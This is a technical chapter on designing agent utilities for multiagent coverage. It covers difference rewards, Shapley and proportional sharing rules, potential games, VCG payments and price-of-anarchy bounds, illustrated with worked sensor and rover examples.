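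### Two early experiments

The first tests of these ideas, from around 2000, used simple learners so that differences in the results would come from the utilities.

Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of the bar problem mentioned earlier, in which 60 agents each choose which of seven nights to attend. A night with y agents adds y·exp(−y/c) to the total reward, which is highest when y = c. In the version where each agent attends one night, c is 3. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a total of about 6.6, while an even spread gives about 3.4. Most agents therefore have to attend a night that adds almost nothing to the total.

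Each agent kept a running estimate of the payoff from each of its seven options, giving more weight to recent weeks, and usually picked an option with a high estimate. Wolpert and Tumer tested the shared total against payoffs based on three comparison actions: staying home, attending every night, and the average action, which attends every night by an equal fraction. They varied the number of nights each agent attended from one to six and averaged the results over 20 runs.

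The average action did well in every version. Staying home did slightly worse as the number of nights rose. The shared total did poorly throughout and declined more steeply. Attending every night was a poor comparison when agents attended only one or two nights. For an agent that attends one night, this comparison leaves a payoff that depends on the six nights it did not attend, so the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. At six nights out of seven, attending every night matched the average action, since the two are almost the same.

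The average action also worked across a wider range of settings for how randomly the agents explored. However, like the shared total, it requires each agent to know the attendance on all seven nights.

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 2003) reports a similar result from a simulation in which each of 100 people uses three of four music formats. Comparing a person with someone who uses all four formats worked better than comparing them with someone who uses none. Using all four is closer to what people in the model do.

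The other experiment, by Tumer and Wolpert, concerns a set of imperfect measuring devices, each with its own fixed error a_k. The task is to choose a subset whose average error is as close to zero as possible, that is, to minimise |Σ n_k a_k| / Σ n_k, where n_k is 1 if device k is in the subset and 0 if not. Each device has its own learning agent, which decides whether to include it. Tumer and Wolpert used 100 devices and ran 20 sets of errors 50 times each, for a total of 1,000 runs of 200 steps.

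Agents with the aristocrat utility found the best subsets. Agents that received the shared objective had trouble learning and did worse than a greedy search that generated new subsets and kept any improvement. The gap between the aristocrat utility and greedy search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of 20 at 1,000 devices. Every other method, including the comparison with a fixed action, improved with the number of devices only about as fast as choosing at random.

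That factor of 20 doesn't carry over directly to sensor coverage. Greedy search was a weak baseline over such short runs, and the aristocrat agents also received information about their other option at every step. The devices are an extreme case because each one's effect depends on the sum of all the others' errors, so every agent faces noise from the whole system. In a coverage problem with short sensing ranges, comparison with absence already removes most of the noise.

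Results from the token-collecting robots fit this explanation. In Tumer and Agogino's *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (2002), 100 robots started near the middle of a grid whose most valuable tokens were in one corner. The average action clearly beat absence there, but both did well when the tokens were spread more widely. Absence is a reasonable first choice for coverage because it needs the least information, but the average action is worth the extra information it needs when many sensors compete for the same few cells.

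### Rovers that learn from difference rewards

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error, researchers call these utilities difference rewards. In a standard test, simulated planetary rovers drive around a plane and observe points of interest. Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, gave each point a value and divided it by the squared distance to the closest rover, with a minimum distance of 5 units. Only the closest observation of each point counts, as with the cameras scored by their best image. For each point, the closest rover therefore receives the score of its own observation minus the score the next closest rover's would earn, and the others receive 0.

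Each rover steered with a small neural network whose eight inputs described the points and the other rovers in four directions. The rover kept ten networks. In each 15-step episode it tried a slightly altered copy of one, scored the copy and discarded the worst network. Agogino and Tumer scored the networks in three ways: by the team's total, by the rover's own observations regardless of the other rovers, and by the difference reward.

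With ten rovers and fixed points, rovers scored on their own observations quickly learned to drive towards a point, but then stopped improving because they went to points that others were already watching. Rovers scored on the team's total learned slowly but eventually overtook them. Rovers scored on the difference reward did best by a wide margin. They also did best in a test with 30 rovers and new random points in every episode, where they had to learn a general way of behaving instead of a route. The difference reward's largest improvement over the team's total was 600%. In 2008, Agogino and Tumer reported improvements of up to 400% with noisy sensors, faulty motors and limited communication, and the advantage grew as these conditions got worse.

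### When one observer is not enough

Some observations need several rovers at once. Suppose a point is worth 10, but only if at least three rovers are there. The first two to arrive add nothing to W, so their difference rewards are 0. When the third arrives, W rises to 10, and each of the three now has a difference reward of 10, because the observation would fail if any one of them were missing. Until then, a rover at the point gets the same reward as one that is nowhere near any point.

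Learning therefore depends on enough rovers arriving together by chance. If each of ten rovers independently has a 5% chance of being at the point, a rover that gets there finds at least two others about 7% of the time. If the task needs six rovers, it finds at least five others about once in 30,000 visits.

If no single move changes W, no single move changes a difference utility either, whichever comparison action it uses, so having every rover stay away is an equilibrium with W = 0. Fixing this requires changing the reward, the task or the way the rovers explore.

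Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, change the reward by adding imaginary partners. The idea is to ask how much W would rise if n more copies of rover i were beside it, and to divide the increase by n:

D++(i, n) = [W(with n extra copies of i) − W] / n

In the example, a rover alone at the point needs two imaginary partners, so it receives 10/2 = 5. When two rovers are there, each needs one imaginary partner and receives 10/1 = 10. With three, the method returns to the ordinary difference reward, which is also 10. The reward now rises as partners gather, so a rover has a reason to stay near the point before the others arrive.

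The method gives up exact alignment between each rover's reward and W. Suppose three rovers can choose between point A, worth 30, and point B, worth 10, and both points need all three. With two rovers at B and one at A, the lone rover receives 30/2 = 15. Moving to B would raise W from 0 to 10 but lower its own reward to 10. Here the other two do better by joining it at A, which raises W to 30, but the method doesn't guarantee such a good outcome.

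Copies of the same rover don't help if a point needs different kinds of rover, such as one with a camera and one with a drill. In Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer's (2019) *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, each rover learns which kinds of imaginary partner tend to produce a reward by sampling partners according to its current estimate and updating that estimate from the results. In simulations with ten rovers and 18 points, this method did more than 40% better than picking partner types at random, and it still worked well with up to 15 types.

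Another fix is to change the task during training. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019) gradually change the size of the area and the number of robots that each task requires. The final stage of training still uses the original objective, but the method needs a simulator in which the designer can change the requirements.

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, work on exploration instead. At each step, their method estimates how common a rover's current observation is in the team's recent experience and compares it with how common its previous observation was, so the previous observation takes the place of the comparison action. The published algorithm then reverses the sign of the difference, so a rover earns a larger bonus for an observation rarer than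 its last one. The method adds this bonus to the team's reward.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested teams of three to six rovers with a single point that the whole team had to observe. Rovers rewarded only for varying their own observations never learned to observe it, while those with the new bonus did. The tests don't include imaginary partners, so they don't show whether those or the bonus work better. The bonus also uses the point's value as a multiplier once a rover is within observation range, which hints at where to stay. The researchers expect the estimates to become less accurate as teams grow.

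A more general approach is to assign credit to groups. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the team's reward as a sum of parts, where each part can be earned only if a particular set of k agents cooperates. In the rover example, k is 3, and a comparison that changes one rover at a time misses the gain from moving all three. Assigning credit to groups is difficult because there are so many of them, with 4,060 groups of three among 30 rovers.

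### Comparison actions in current reinforcement learning

Recent methods often have to divide credit over time as well as among agents. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers teams that receive one reward at the end of an episode, so each agent must learn both whether it helped and which of its actions helped.

Teams of language models that solve a problem by passing messages face the same difficulty. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, measure a model's marginal contribution by comparing the team's result with its result when that model is removed. Their method often improved two-model teams on mathematics problems, though the gains varied between models and sets of problems.

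Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use a credit rule much closer to the aristocrat utility. They go back to the point just before a message, sample several alternative messages from the same model, and let the rest of the team finish the job after each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. They freeze the models while collecting these samples so that the probabilities behind the average can't shift, which deals with the self-consistency problem within each training round.

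They also find that removing a message changes the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount, so the alternatives stay in the right order. But this amount differs between points in the conversation, which distorts comparisons between agents.

In a two-model team, rerunning each alternative four times produced a ranking of the messages that had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference. The correlation was 0.29 for a separate network trained to predict the messages' value. After training, the team solved 82.8% of a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run received the same score.

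This method requires returning the system exactly to an earlier state. That is possible with a text conversation if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, but not with a group of real rovers. For rovers, working out what another action would have achieved requires a simulator or a known formula for W.

Even exact reruns don't help when an action has almost no effect. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for the opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two models and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It fell mainly because the choice of opening message made very little difference to the final result in the longer chain, although the noise had also grown somewhat.

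## Sharing out the covered value among the sensors

When both sensors in the example watch X, they cover a cell worth 10, yet each one's marginal contribution is 0. A designer can instead divide each cell's covered value among the sensors watching it, and set each sensor's utility to the total of its shares. If the shares of every cell add up to the value covered there, the utilities add up to W, so the design is budget-balanced.

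The simplest rule of this type is equal share. When j sensors watch cell r, each receives v_r · w(j)/j, so the utility rule is f(j) = w(j)/j. Under simple coverage, a sensor receives a cell's full value when it is alone there, half when there are two sensors and a third when there are three. For detection with p = 0.5, two sensors on a cell worth 10 cover 7.5 and receive 3.75 each. If each instead received its marginal contribution of 2.5, a third of the covered value would be left unassigned.

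### Equal shares compared with marginal contributions

The table shows both rules in the running example and in a second example, where each of two sensors can watch either A, worth 10, or B, worth 4. Sensor 1's utility comes first in each pair of numbers.

| Joint choice | W | Equal shares | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Y, X) | 19 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| (X, Z) | 11 | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
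| (X, X) | 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| (Y, Z) | 10 | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| (A, B) | 14 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| (B, A) | 14 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 |
| (A, A) | 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| (B, B) | 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the running example, the rules differ only at (X, X), but this removes the poor equilibrium. At (X, Z), sensor 2 now gains by joining sensor 1 on X, because half of 10 is more than 1. Sensor 1's utility then drops to 5, so it moves to Y, where it receives 9. Neither sensor gains by moving from (Y, X), which is the only equilibrium, with W = 19.

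In the second example, equal sharing does worse. At (A, B), sensor 2 receives 4 and would receive 5 by joining sensor 1 on A. At (A, A), neither sensor gains by leaving, since B is worth only 4. Both sensors therefore end up on A with W = 10, and the best arrangement, worth 14, is not an equilibrium. With marginal contributions, a sensor that joins the other on A receives 0, so the only equilibria are (A, B) and (B, A), both with W = 14.

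Both results arise because, under simple coverage, a sensor that joins an occupied cell adds nothing to W and takes its whole share from the sensors already there. Equal sharing therefore rewards crowding onto valuable cells, but it also gives the sensors already there an incentive to leave. Crowding helps in the running example because sensor 1 has a good alternative and sensor 2 does not. It hurts in the second example because the sensors have the same options and the only alternative is worth less than half as much as the crowded cell. If B were worth 6, equal sharing would reach the optimum there too.

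### Why interchangeable sensors always have an equilibrium

Equal sharing is safe when sensors are interchangeable, meaning that a cell's covered value depends only on how many sensors watch it. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that any utility rule f(j) then produces a congestion game, in which the payoff from a cell depends only on the number of players using it. Every such game has a potential:

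Φ = Σ v_r · [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(j_r)], summed over all cells r.

When a sensor leaves a cell with j sensors on it, Φ loses the term v_r · f(j), which equals the sensor's payoff there. When the sensor joins another cell, Φ gains a term equal to its new payoff. Φ and the sensor's utility therefore change by the same amount.

For equal shares, Φ is 19 at (Y, X), 15 at (X, X), 11 at (X, Z) and 10 at (Y, Z), so the layout with the highest Φ, (Y, X), is also the best one. In the second example, however, Φ is 15 at (A, A) and only 14 at (A, B). The sensors still reach a stable layout, but their moves increase Φ and do not necessarily increase W.

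### Unequal sensors can cycle

When sensors differ in quality, a cell's covered value depends on which sensors are there. If a set S of sensors covers value W_r(S) in cell r, equal share gives each sensor W_r(S)/|S|, where |S| is the number of sensors in S. Under this rule, an equilibrium may not exist.

Marden and Wierman show this with two sensors and two cells, here called C and D. On C, sensor 1 alone covers a value of 6, sensor 2 alone covers 4, and together they cover 6. On D, the figures are 5, 1 and 10. The table's last column gives the Shapley shares, which a later paragraph explains.

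| Joint choice | W | Equal shares | Sensor that gains by moving under equal shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 6 | 3, 3 | Sensor 1, from 3 to 5 on D | 4, 2 |
| (D, C) | 9 | 5, 4 | Sensor 2, from 4 to 5 on D | 5, 4 |
| (D, D) | 10 | 5, 5 | Sensor 1, from 5 to 6 on C | 7, 3 |
| (C, D) | 7 | 6, 1 | Sensor 2, from 1 to 3 on C | 6, 1 |

Each move leads to the next row, and the last move leads back to the first row. In every layout, one of the sensors can raise its own payoff by moving, so there is no equilibrium, and sensors that keep making such moves cycle forever. Marden and Wierman attribute the problem to the equal split, which doesn't match what each sensor contributes.

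Cell D has increasing returns, since the two sensors cover 10 together but only 5 + 1 = 6 separately. Such cycles can also occur with diminishing returns. Suppose a good sensor detects events with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.2, and they choose between two cells worth 10 each. On separate cells they receive 9 and 2. On the same cell they detect an event with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, so each receives half of 9.2, or 4.6. The poor sensor therefore always gains by joining the good one, and the good one always gains by leaving. Because this is ordinary detection with independent sensors, a designer with a mixed fleet should check for cycles before using equal shares.

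### Shares in proportion to ability

Proportional share gives each sensor i a fixed positive weight ω_i and divides the value according to the weights:

sensor i's share of cell r = W_r(S) · ω_i / Σ ω_j, summed over the sensors j in S.

Marden and Wierman prove that the weights ω_i = p_i guarantee an equilibrium when each sensor watches one cell at a time and has a fixed detection probability. The weights ω_i = p_i/(1 − p_i) also guarantee one, provided every p_i is below 1. If the good and poor sensors share a cell, they receive about 7.5 and 1.7 under the first weights, and about 8.95 and 0.25 under the second. Either way, each receives less than it would alone, so they watch different cells and W is 11.

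These results follow from three conditions that Marden and Wierman set on how any two sensors' payoffs compare. First, the order of strength must be consistent: if one sensor receives more than another when they share a cell, it must never receive less when they share any other cell, whichever other sensors are present. Second, the stronger sensor must never benefit when the weaker one joins it. Third, sharing must not raise the ratio of the weaker sensor's payoff to the stronger one's. The ratio when each is on a given cell without the other must be at least as high as the ratio when they share any cell.

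Equal sharing violates the last condition in the detection example, because the ratio is 2/9 when the sensors are apart and 1 when they are together. With weights p_i, the ratio is 2/9 in both cases.

The proof builds an equilibrium by letting the sensors choose in order of strength, strongest first. Under the three conditions, the later choices of weaker sensors never make it worthwhile for a sensor to move. But a game with an equilibrium can still have cycles of improving moves, and Marden and Wierman left open whether their conditions also produce a potential game. A designer who relies on these rules therefore needs a learning rule that does not depend on a potential.

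The restriction to one cell per sensor also matters. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, note that proportional shares do not guarantee an equilibrium in every game, even when W depends only on the number of sensors in each cell. A camera that sees several cells needs a different rule.

### The Shapley share

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing joint gains in 1953 that works for unequal sensors and for any combination of cells. Imagine that the sensors on a cell arrive one at a time, and credit each with the value it adds on arrival. A sensor's Shapley share is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. For a group M of m sensors on cell r, sensor i receives

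Σ [(m − |S|)! (|S| − 1)! / m!] · [W_r(S) − W_r(S without i)], summed over every subset S of M that contains i.

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the other members of S arrive before i and everyone else arrives after it. Marden and Wierman misprint this weight in their 2008 conference paper, with (m − 2)! instead of (m − |S|)!, and Gopalakrishnan repeats the misprint. A designer who copies it will see no difference with two sensors, but with three the weights sum to 5/6 instead of 1, so the shares no longer add up to the covered value.

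When the good and poor sensors share a cell worth 10, the good one adds 9 if it arrives first and 9.2 − 2 = 7.2 if it arrives second, for an average of 8.1. The poor one adds 2 if first and 0.2 if second, for an average of 1.1. The shares add up to 9.2, and each sensor would get more if it were alone in the cell.

The Shapley share also stops the cycle between C and D. The only equilibrium is (D, C), where W = 9. The best layout is (D, D), where W = 10, but sensor 2 leaves it because doing so raises its payoff from 3 to 4. With marginal contributions, (D, D) is the only equilibrium, but the contributions there are 9 and 5, which add up to 14, more than the covered value of 10.

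### Why the Shapley share has a potential

Any covered value is a sum of terms for individual sensors and terms for groups. On C, the sensors cover 6 and 4 separately but only 6 together, so the pair has a term of −4. On D, they cover 5 and 1 separately but 10 together, so the pair's term is +4. With more sensors, every group T can have a term q_T, which counts only when the whole group is present.

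The Shapley share divides each term equally among the group's members. On C, each sensor takes half of the −4, so they receive 6 − 2 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2. Let Φ be the sum of q_T/|T| over all groups that are fully present, across all the cells. When a sensor leaves or joins a cell, only the terms for groups that include it disappear or appear. The sensor receives q_T/|T| from each of those groups, so its utility changes by exactly as much as Φ. In the example, Φ is 8 at (C, C), 9 at (D, C), 8 at (D, D) and 7 at (C, D). Each of the four moves between these layouts changes both Φ and the moving sensor's Shapley share by 1.

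Equal sharing of the whole covered value lacks this structure when sensors differ, because it gives a sensor part of the value that another sensor would have covered alone.

Marginal contribution uses the same terms but gives every member of a group the full q_T, so its potential is W and the sensors' utilities need not sum to W. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use this link to convert one type of rule into the other. A sensor's Shapley share of W equals its marginal contribution to Φ, so the share is perfectly aligned with Φ rather than with W, the intended objective. Marden and Roughgarden note in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* that the Shapley share is the same as the equal share when sensors are interchangeable. The Shapley share therefore also fails at (A, A).

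### What the Shapley share costs to compute

Computing a sensor's marginal contribution requires two values of W. Computing its Shapley share in a cell with m sensors requires its contribution to each of the 2^(m−1) possible groups of the other sensors, which is more than 500 million groups when m is 30. The sensor also needs information about what each group would cover, although almost none of these groups will ever form.

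Far fewer combinations need evaluating when there are only a few types of sensor, since only the number of each type matters. With 15 sensors of each of two types, there are at most 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. For the detection objective, the calculation is also fast when every sensor is different. Sensor i adds v_r · p_i times the probability that all the sensors ahead of it miss the event. The sum of these probabilities over all groups of a given size is a coefficient of the polynomial formed by multiplying (1 + (1 − p_j)x) over every other sensor j. Calculating all the coefficients takes roughly m² steps, which is easily manageable for 30 sensors. But each sensor needs the others' individual detection probabilities, whereas to calculate its marginal contribution it needs only their combined probability of missing an event.

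### Which balanced rules always work

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that every budget-balanced rule that guarantees an equilibrium belongs to a family they call generalised weighted Shapley values. The theorem holds for any given objective that adds up over cells, as long as the rule has to guarantee an equilibrium for every possible set of cells and every list of options. Earlier work had established the result only for a specially chosen worst-case objective.

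Rules in this family divide each group's term q_T among its members, not necessarily equally. A weighted Shapley value divides it in proportion to fixed weights. The generalised version also ranks the sensors in priority classes, and only members of the highest class present in the group receive a share.

If every sensor is in a class of its own, the sensors have a fixed order, and each receives the value it adds to the coverage of those ahead of it. This takes no more computation than a marginal contribution, and the shares add up to exactly W. In the example with A and B, the first sensor takes A and the second takes B, so W is 14. A sensor's share doesn't depend on the sensors behind it, so the rule reproduces a greedy algorithm with a fixed order. In the running example, W is therefore 19 if sensor 2 comes first and only 11 if sensor 1 does.

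The theorem also covers rules that do not balance. Any rule that always guarantees an equilibrium must be a generalised weighted Shapley value of some function, though not necessarily of W. All such rules produce potential games or close variants of them. Potential games are only a small part of the games that have equilibria, but a designer who wants guaranteed stability on unknown terrain gains nothing by looking beyond them. The theorem applies only to rules that guarantee an equilibrium for every list of options, so it does not exclude the proportional rules for single-cell sensors, whose guarantee is narrower. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues leave open which restrictions on the sensors' options make other rules possible.

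Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, prove that no local, scalable and budget-balanced utility design can guarantee that the best layout is an equilibrium. They overcome this limitation by adding a state to the game, so that utilities no longer depend only on the current actions. How far equilibria can fall below the optimum under each rule must be calculated separately.

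### Sensors with different owners

A single owner of all the sensors has little reason to accept these restrictions. This changes when the sensors belong to different owners and the utilities become payments. Suppose a customer pays the value of whatever the sensors cover. At (D, D), marginal contributions would require the operator to pay out 14 after receiving 10. With diminishing returns, marginal contributions never cause such a shortfall, but they may pay the owners too little. Two sensors that both watch X would receive nothing, so their owners might switch them off. A balanced rule passes on the full 10 that the customer pays.

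Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Computational mechanism design for multi-sensor information fusion*, consider networks in which individually owned sensors interact and share data. *Incentive Mechanisms for Community Sensing* uses the example of air pollution, where sensor owners report measurements to a centre that can influence them only through incentives to send accurate and useful reports. Both works use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have private information. Marden and Roughgarden contrast it with utility design, where the designer writes the agents' preferences and so does not need to discover them. Mechanism design also usually assumes a centre that can allocate everything, and a distributed sensor network has no such centre.

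The best-known mechanisms are named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, and usually go by the initials VCG. Participants report what each outcome is worth to them or costs them, and the centre chooses the outcome with the highest reported total. In the words of Wooldridge (2021), in *Understanding Mechanism Design*, each participant is then "taxed according to the loss of utility that their presence causes to others". For a sensor network, where the owners supply coverage, the centre would pay owner i

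[coverage in the chosen plan − the other owners' reported costs] − [the best total achievable without sensor i].

Under VCG, an owner who reports truthfully makes a profit equal to the best total with its sensor minus the best total without it. This is a marginal contribution, and like any difference utility it subtracts a term that the participant cannot influence. The marginal contribution used in utility design calculates that term with the other sensors left where they are, whereas VCG uses their best positions without the removed sensor. At (Y, X), with no costs, sensor 2's ordinary marginal contribution is 19 − 9 = 10. Under VCG, its owner receives only 19 − 10 = 9, because sensor 1 would move to X if sensor 2 were absent.

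This difference matters when an owner can lie. Suppose that watching Y costs sensor 1's owner nothing, and that the operator pays each owner its sensor's marginal contribution to coverage. At (Y, X), sensor 1's owner receives 19 − 10 = 9. If the owner claims that watching Y costs 10, and the sensor's software subtracts this cost from its utility, the sensors settle at (X, Z), as they did earlier with a real energy cost of 10. Coverage falls from 19 to 11, but the owner's payment rises to 11 − 1 = 10. The payment rises because the lie moves sensor 2 from X to Z, which reduces the coverage sensor 2 would provide alone, the amount the operator subtracts, from 10 to 1. Alignment doesn't prevent this because it concerns changes in one sensor's action while the others' actions stay fixed.

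Under VCG, the same lie also leads the centre to choose (X, Z), because (Y, X) appears to be worth only 19 − 10 = 9. But the best total without sensor 1 is still 10, so the owner receives 11 − 10 = 1 instead of the 9 it would have received by being truthful.

VCG requires a central planner to collect every report and find the best plan, which is the hard computation that distributed control was meant to avoid. If the planner finds only an approximately best plan, truthful reporting may no longer be the best strategy. The payments also do not always balance. *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, lists weak budget balance, under which the planner never loses money, as a property that requires extra assumptions.

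Part of the theory of sharing rules also applies when owners have their own preferences. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that if an owner's value for each action is known, it can be written as an extra cell that only that owner's sensor can cover, so their existence results still hold. They describe the case where these values are private as a difficult open problem.

Owners can gain by overstating their sensors' ability, even under VCG. If the owner of the poor sensor claims a detection probability of 0.9 instead of 0.2, a formula based on that claim credits the sensor with 9 instead of 2 for being the only one to watch a cell worth 10. Standard VCG payments would have the same flaw, because the owner's claim would affect the coverage figure that determines its own payment. The operator could instead pay for confirmed detections. If it pays 10 whenever an event occurs and the sensor detects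 it, the owner receives 2 per event on average, whatever it claimed. The operator would need a way to confirm that each reported event occurred and that the sensor detected it.

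## When equilibria reach the optimum and how far they can fall short

If a coverage game has a price of stability of 1, the best layout is an equilibrium, but the sensors may still stop at a worse one. A price of anarchy of 1 is a much stronger guarantee, because it means that every equilibrium is a best layout. Often a designer can prove only that every equilibrium achieves at least a known fraction of the best W. This limits the loss but does not imply that the best layout is an equilibrium.

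The examples so far show that some of these claims can hold when others fail. In the two-cell game in the table, each sensor can watch either cell A, worth 10, or cell B, worth 4.

| Game and utility | Is the best layout an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a best layout? | Worst equilibrium ÷ best W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, full cell value | No | No | 10/19 = 0.53 |
| Running example, marginal contributions | Yes | No | 11/19 = 0.58 |
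| Running example, equal shares | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Two-cell game, marginal contributions | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Two-cell game, equal shares | No | No | 10/14 = 0.71 |

### A case where every equilibrium is optimal

Suppose n interchangeable sensors each watch one cell and all choose from the same list of cells. If returns diminish and each sensor's utility is its marginal contribution, every equilibrium maximises W.

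To prove this, let g_r(j) = v_r · [w(j) − w(j−1)] be the amount that the j-th sensor adds to cell r. Diminishing returns mean that g_r(j) never rises as j grows. A sensor on cell r has utility g_r(j_r), and it would have g_s(j_s + 1) if it moved to cell s. A layout is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

g_r(j_r) ≥ g_s(j_s + 1) for every occupied cell r and every other cell s.

This condition also determines whether a division of n units among concave functions is optimal. Moving from an equilibrium to any other division of the n sensors adds as many sensors to some cells as it removes from others, so each added sensor can be paired with a removed one. An added sensor contributes at most g_s(j_s + 1) to its new cell, and a removed one takes away at least g_r(j_r). By the inequality, no pair raises W, so the other division cannot be better. Conversely, if the inequality fails for some pair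 of cells, moving one sensor between them raises W, so the original division is not optimal.

For example, take three sensors with detection probability 0.5 and cells worth 10, 6 and 4. Successive sensors add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 on the first cell, 3 and 1.5 on the second, and 2 and 1 on the third. The three largest gains are 5, 3 and 2.5, so the best layout puts two sensors on the first cell and one on the second, for a total of 10.5. Putting one sensor on each cell gives 10, and the sensor on the third cell would gain by moving to the first, where it would add 2.5 instead of 2.

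The running example does not meet the requirement that sensors share a list. At (X, Z), sensor 2 contributes 1 on Z, and a sensor on Y would contribute 9, so the inequality does not hold. But sensor 2 cannot watch Y, and sensor 1, which can, would gain nothing by leaving X. If both sensors could watch all three cells, the one on Z would move to Y, and every equilibrium would cover X and Y for a total of 19.

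The result also fails when sensors differ in ability. Suppose a sensor with detection probability 0.9 and one with 0.2 can each watch a cell worth 10 or a cell worth 9. If the weak sensor is on the better cell, W is 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. Neither sensor would move, because the strong one would then contribute 7.2 instead of 8.1, and the weak one 0.18 instead of 2. Swapping them would raise W to 9 + 1.8 = 10.8.

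The result also doesn't extend to sensors that watch several cells at once. For example, suppose two cameras share a grid with two rows and three columns, where every cell is worth 1 and each camera can watch one full row or one full column. If the cameras watch different columns, they cover four cells and each contributes 2. If one camera switched to a row, it would watch three cells, but the other camera already covers one of them, so the first would still contribute 2. The cameras can therefore stay at W = 4, although watching both rows would cover all six cells.

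### Vetta's guarantee of one half

A weaker guarantee holds even when sensors have different lists, different abilities and several cells per action. If W is submodular and never falls when a sensor is added, and each sensor's utility is its marginal contribution to W, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best W. Vetta (2002) proved this in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* for a class of games with applications to facility location, traffic routing and auctions, and Marden and Wierman applied it to sensors.

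The proof compares an equilibrium a with a best layout a* by supposing that every sensor has a duplicate. The originals stay at their equilibrium positions, the duplicates take the optimal ones, and W(a ∪ a*) is the coverage of both groups together. The last column of the table shows a check of each step for the equilibrium (X, Z) and the best layout (Y, X).

| Step | Property used | Running example |
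|---|---|---|
| W(a*) ≤ W(a ∪ a*) | Monotonicity | 19 ≤ 20 |
| W(a ∪ a*) ≤ W(a) + Σ U_i(a_i*, a_−i) | Submodularity | 20 ≤ 11 + 9 + 0 |
| Σ U_i(a_i*, a_−i) ≤ Σ U_i(a) | Equilibrium | 9 + 0 ≤ 10 + 1 |
| Σ U_i(a) ≤ W(a) | Submodularity | 10 + 1 ≤ 11 |

The step from W(a*) to W(a ∪ a*) adds the equilibrium sensors to the optimal ones, which cannot reduce coverage. To bound W(a ∪ a*), we start with the originals and add the duplicates one at a time. Because returns diminish, sensor i's duplicate adds no more than it would if only the other n − 1 originals were in place. That amount is U_i(a_i*, a_−i), sensor i's utility if it alone switched to its optimal action. At an equilibrium, no sensor gains from this switch. As noted earlier, marginal contributions never add up to more than W when returns diminish. Combining the four steps gives W(a*) ≤ 2W(a).

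The same argument works whenever each sensor's utility is at least its marginal contribution and the utilities add up to at most W. When returns diminish and sensors are interchangeable, equal shares meet both conditions. Marden and Wierman also give the bound of one half for the Shapley share and for their proportional rules. Giving each sensor the full value of the cell it watches breaks the second condition. If ten sensors all watch the same cell worth 10, their utilities add up to 100 while W is 10, which explains how the ratio in the earlier example could fall to 0.11.

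The proof uses the equilibrium only to establish that no sensor gains by switching to its optimal action, so it can also apply to sensors that keep changing their choices. If no sensor would have had a higher average utility by always taking its optimal action, applying the four steps to averages shows that average coverage is at least half of the optimum.

No better general guarantee is possible for marginal contributions. The running example shows this if X, Y and Z instead have values 1, 1 and 0. At (X, Z), sensor 1 contributes 1 and would contribute the same on Y, while sensor 2 contributes 0 and would contribute the same on X. Neither gains by moving, so (X, Z) is an equilibrium with W = 1, although (Y, X) has W = 2.

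Imperfect detection improves the guarantee. Paccagnan and colleagues derive a formula for the exact worst-case ratio under marginal contributions. For sensors with the same detection probability p, it simplifies to 1/(1 + p), which is 0.5 for perfect sensors, 0.67 for p = 0.5 and 0.8 for p = 0.25. Imperfect sensors leave some value uncovered in the cells they watch, so another sensor still gains something by watching the same cell.

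Two sensors are enough to reach this ratio. Each chooses between its own cell, worth 1, and a pair made up of the other sensor's cell and its own spare cell, worth p. If both watch their own cells, W is 2p. A sensor that switched alone would contribute p(1 − p) + p · p = p, the same as before, so neither gains by switching. If both switched, W would be 2p(1 + p).

### Objectives outside the guarantee

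When returns increase, the submodularity steps fail, and no utility rule f(j) can guarantee that every equilibrium is optimal. Suppose each of n sensors can watch either its own private cell or a common cell, each worth 1, with w(1) = 1. If every sensor watches its private cell, one that moved to the common cell would be alone there and still receive f(1). This layout is therefore an equilibrium under every utility rule. Its coverage is n, but the sensors would obtain w(n) if they all watched the common cell, so no rule can guarantee more than n/w(n) of the optimal coverage. With w(j) = j², this bound is 1/n, or 10% for ten sensors.

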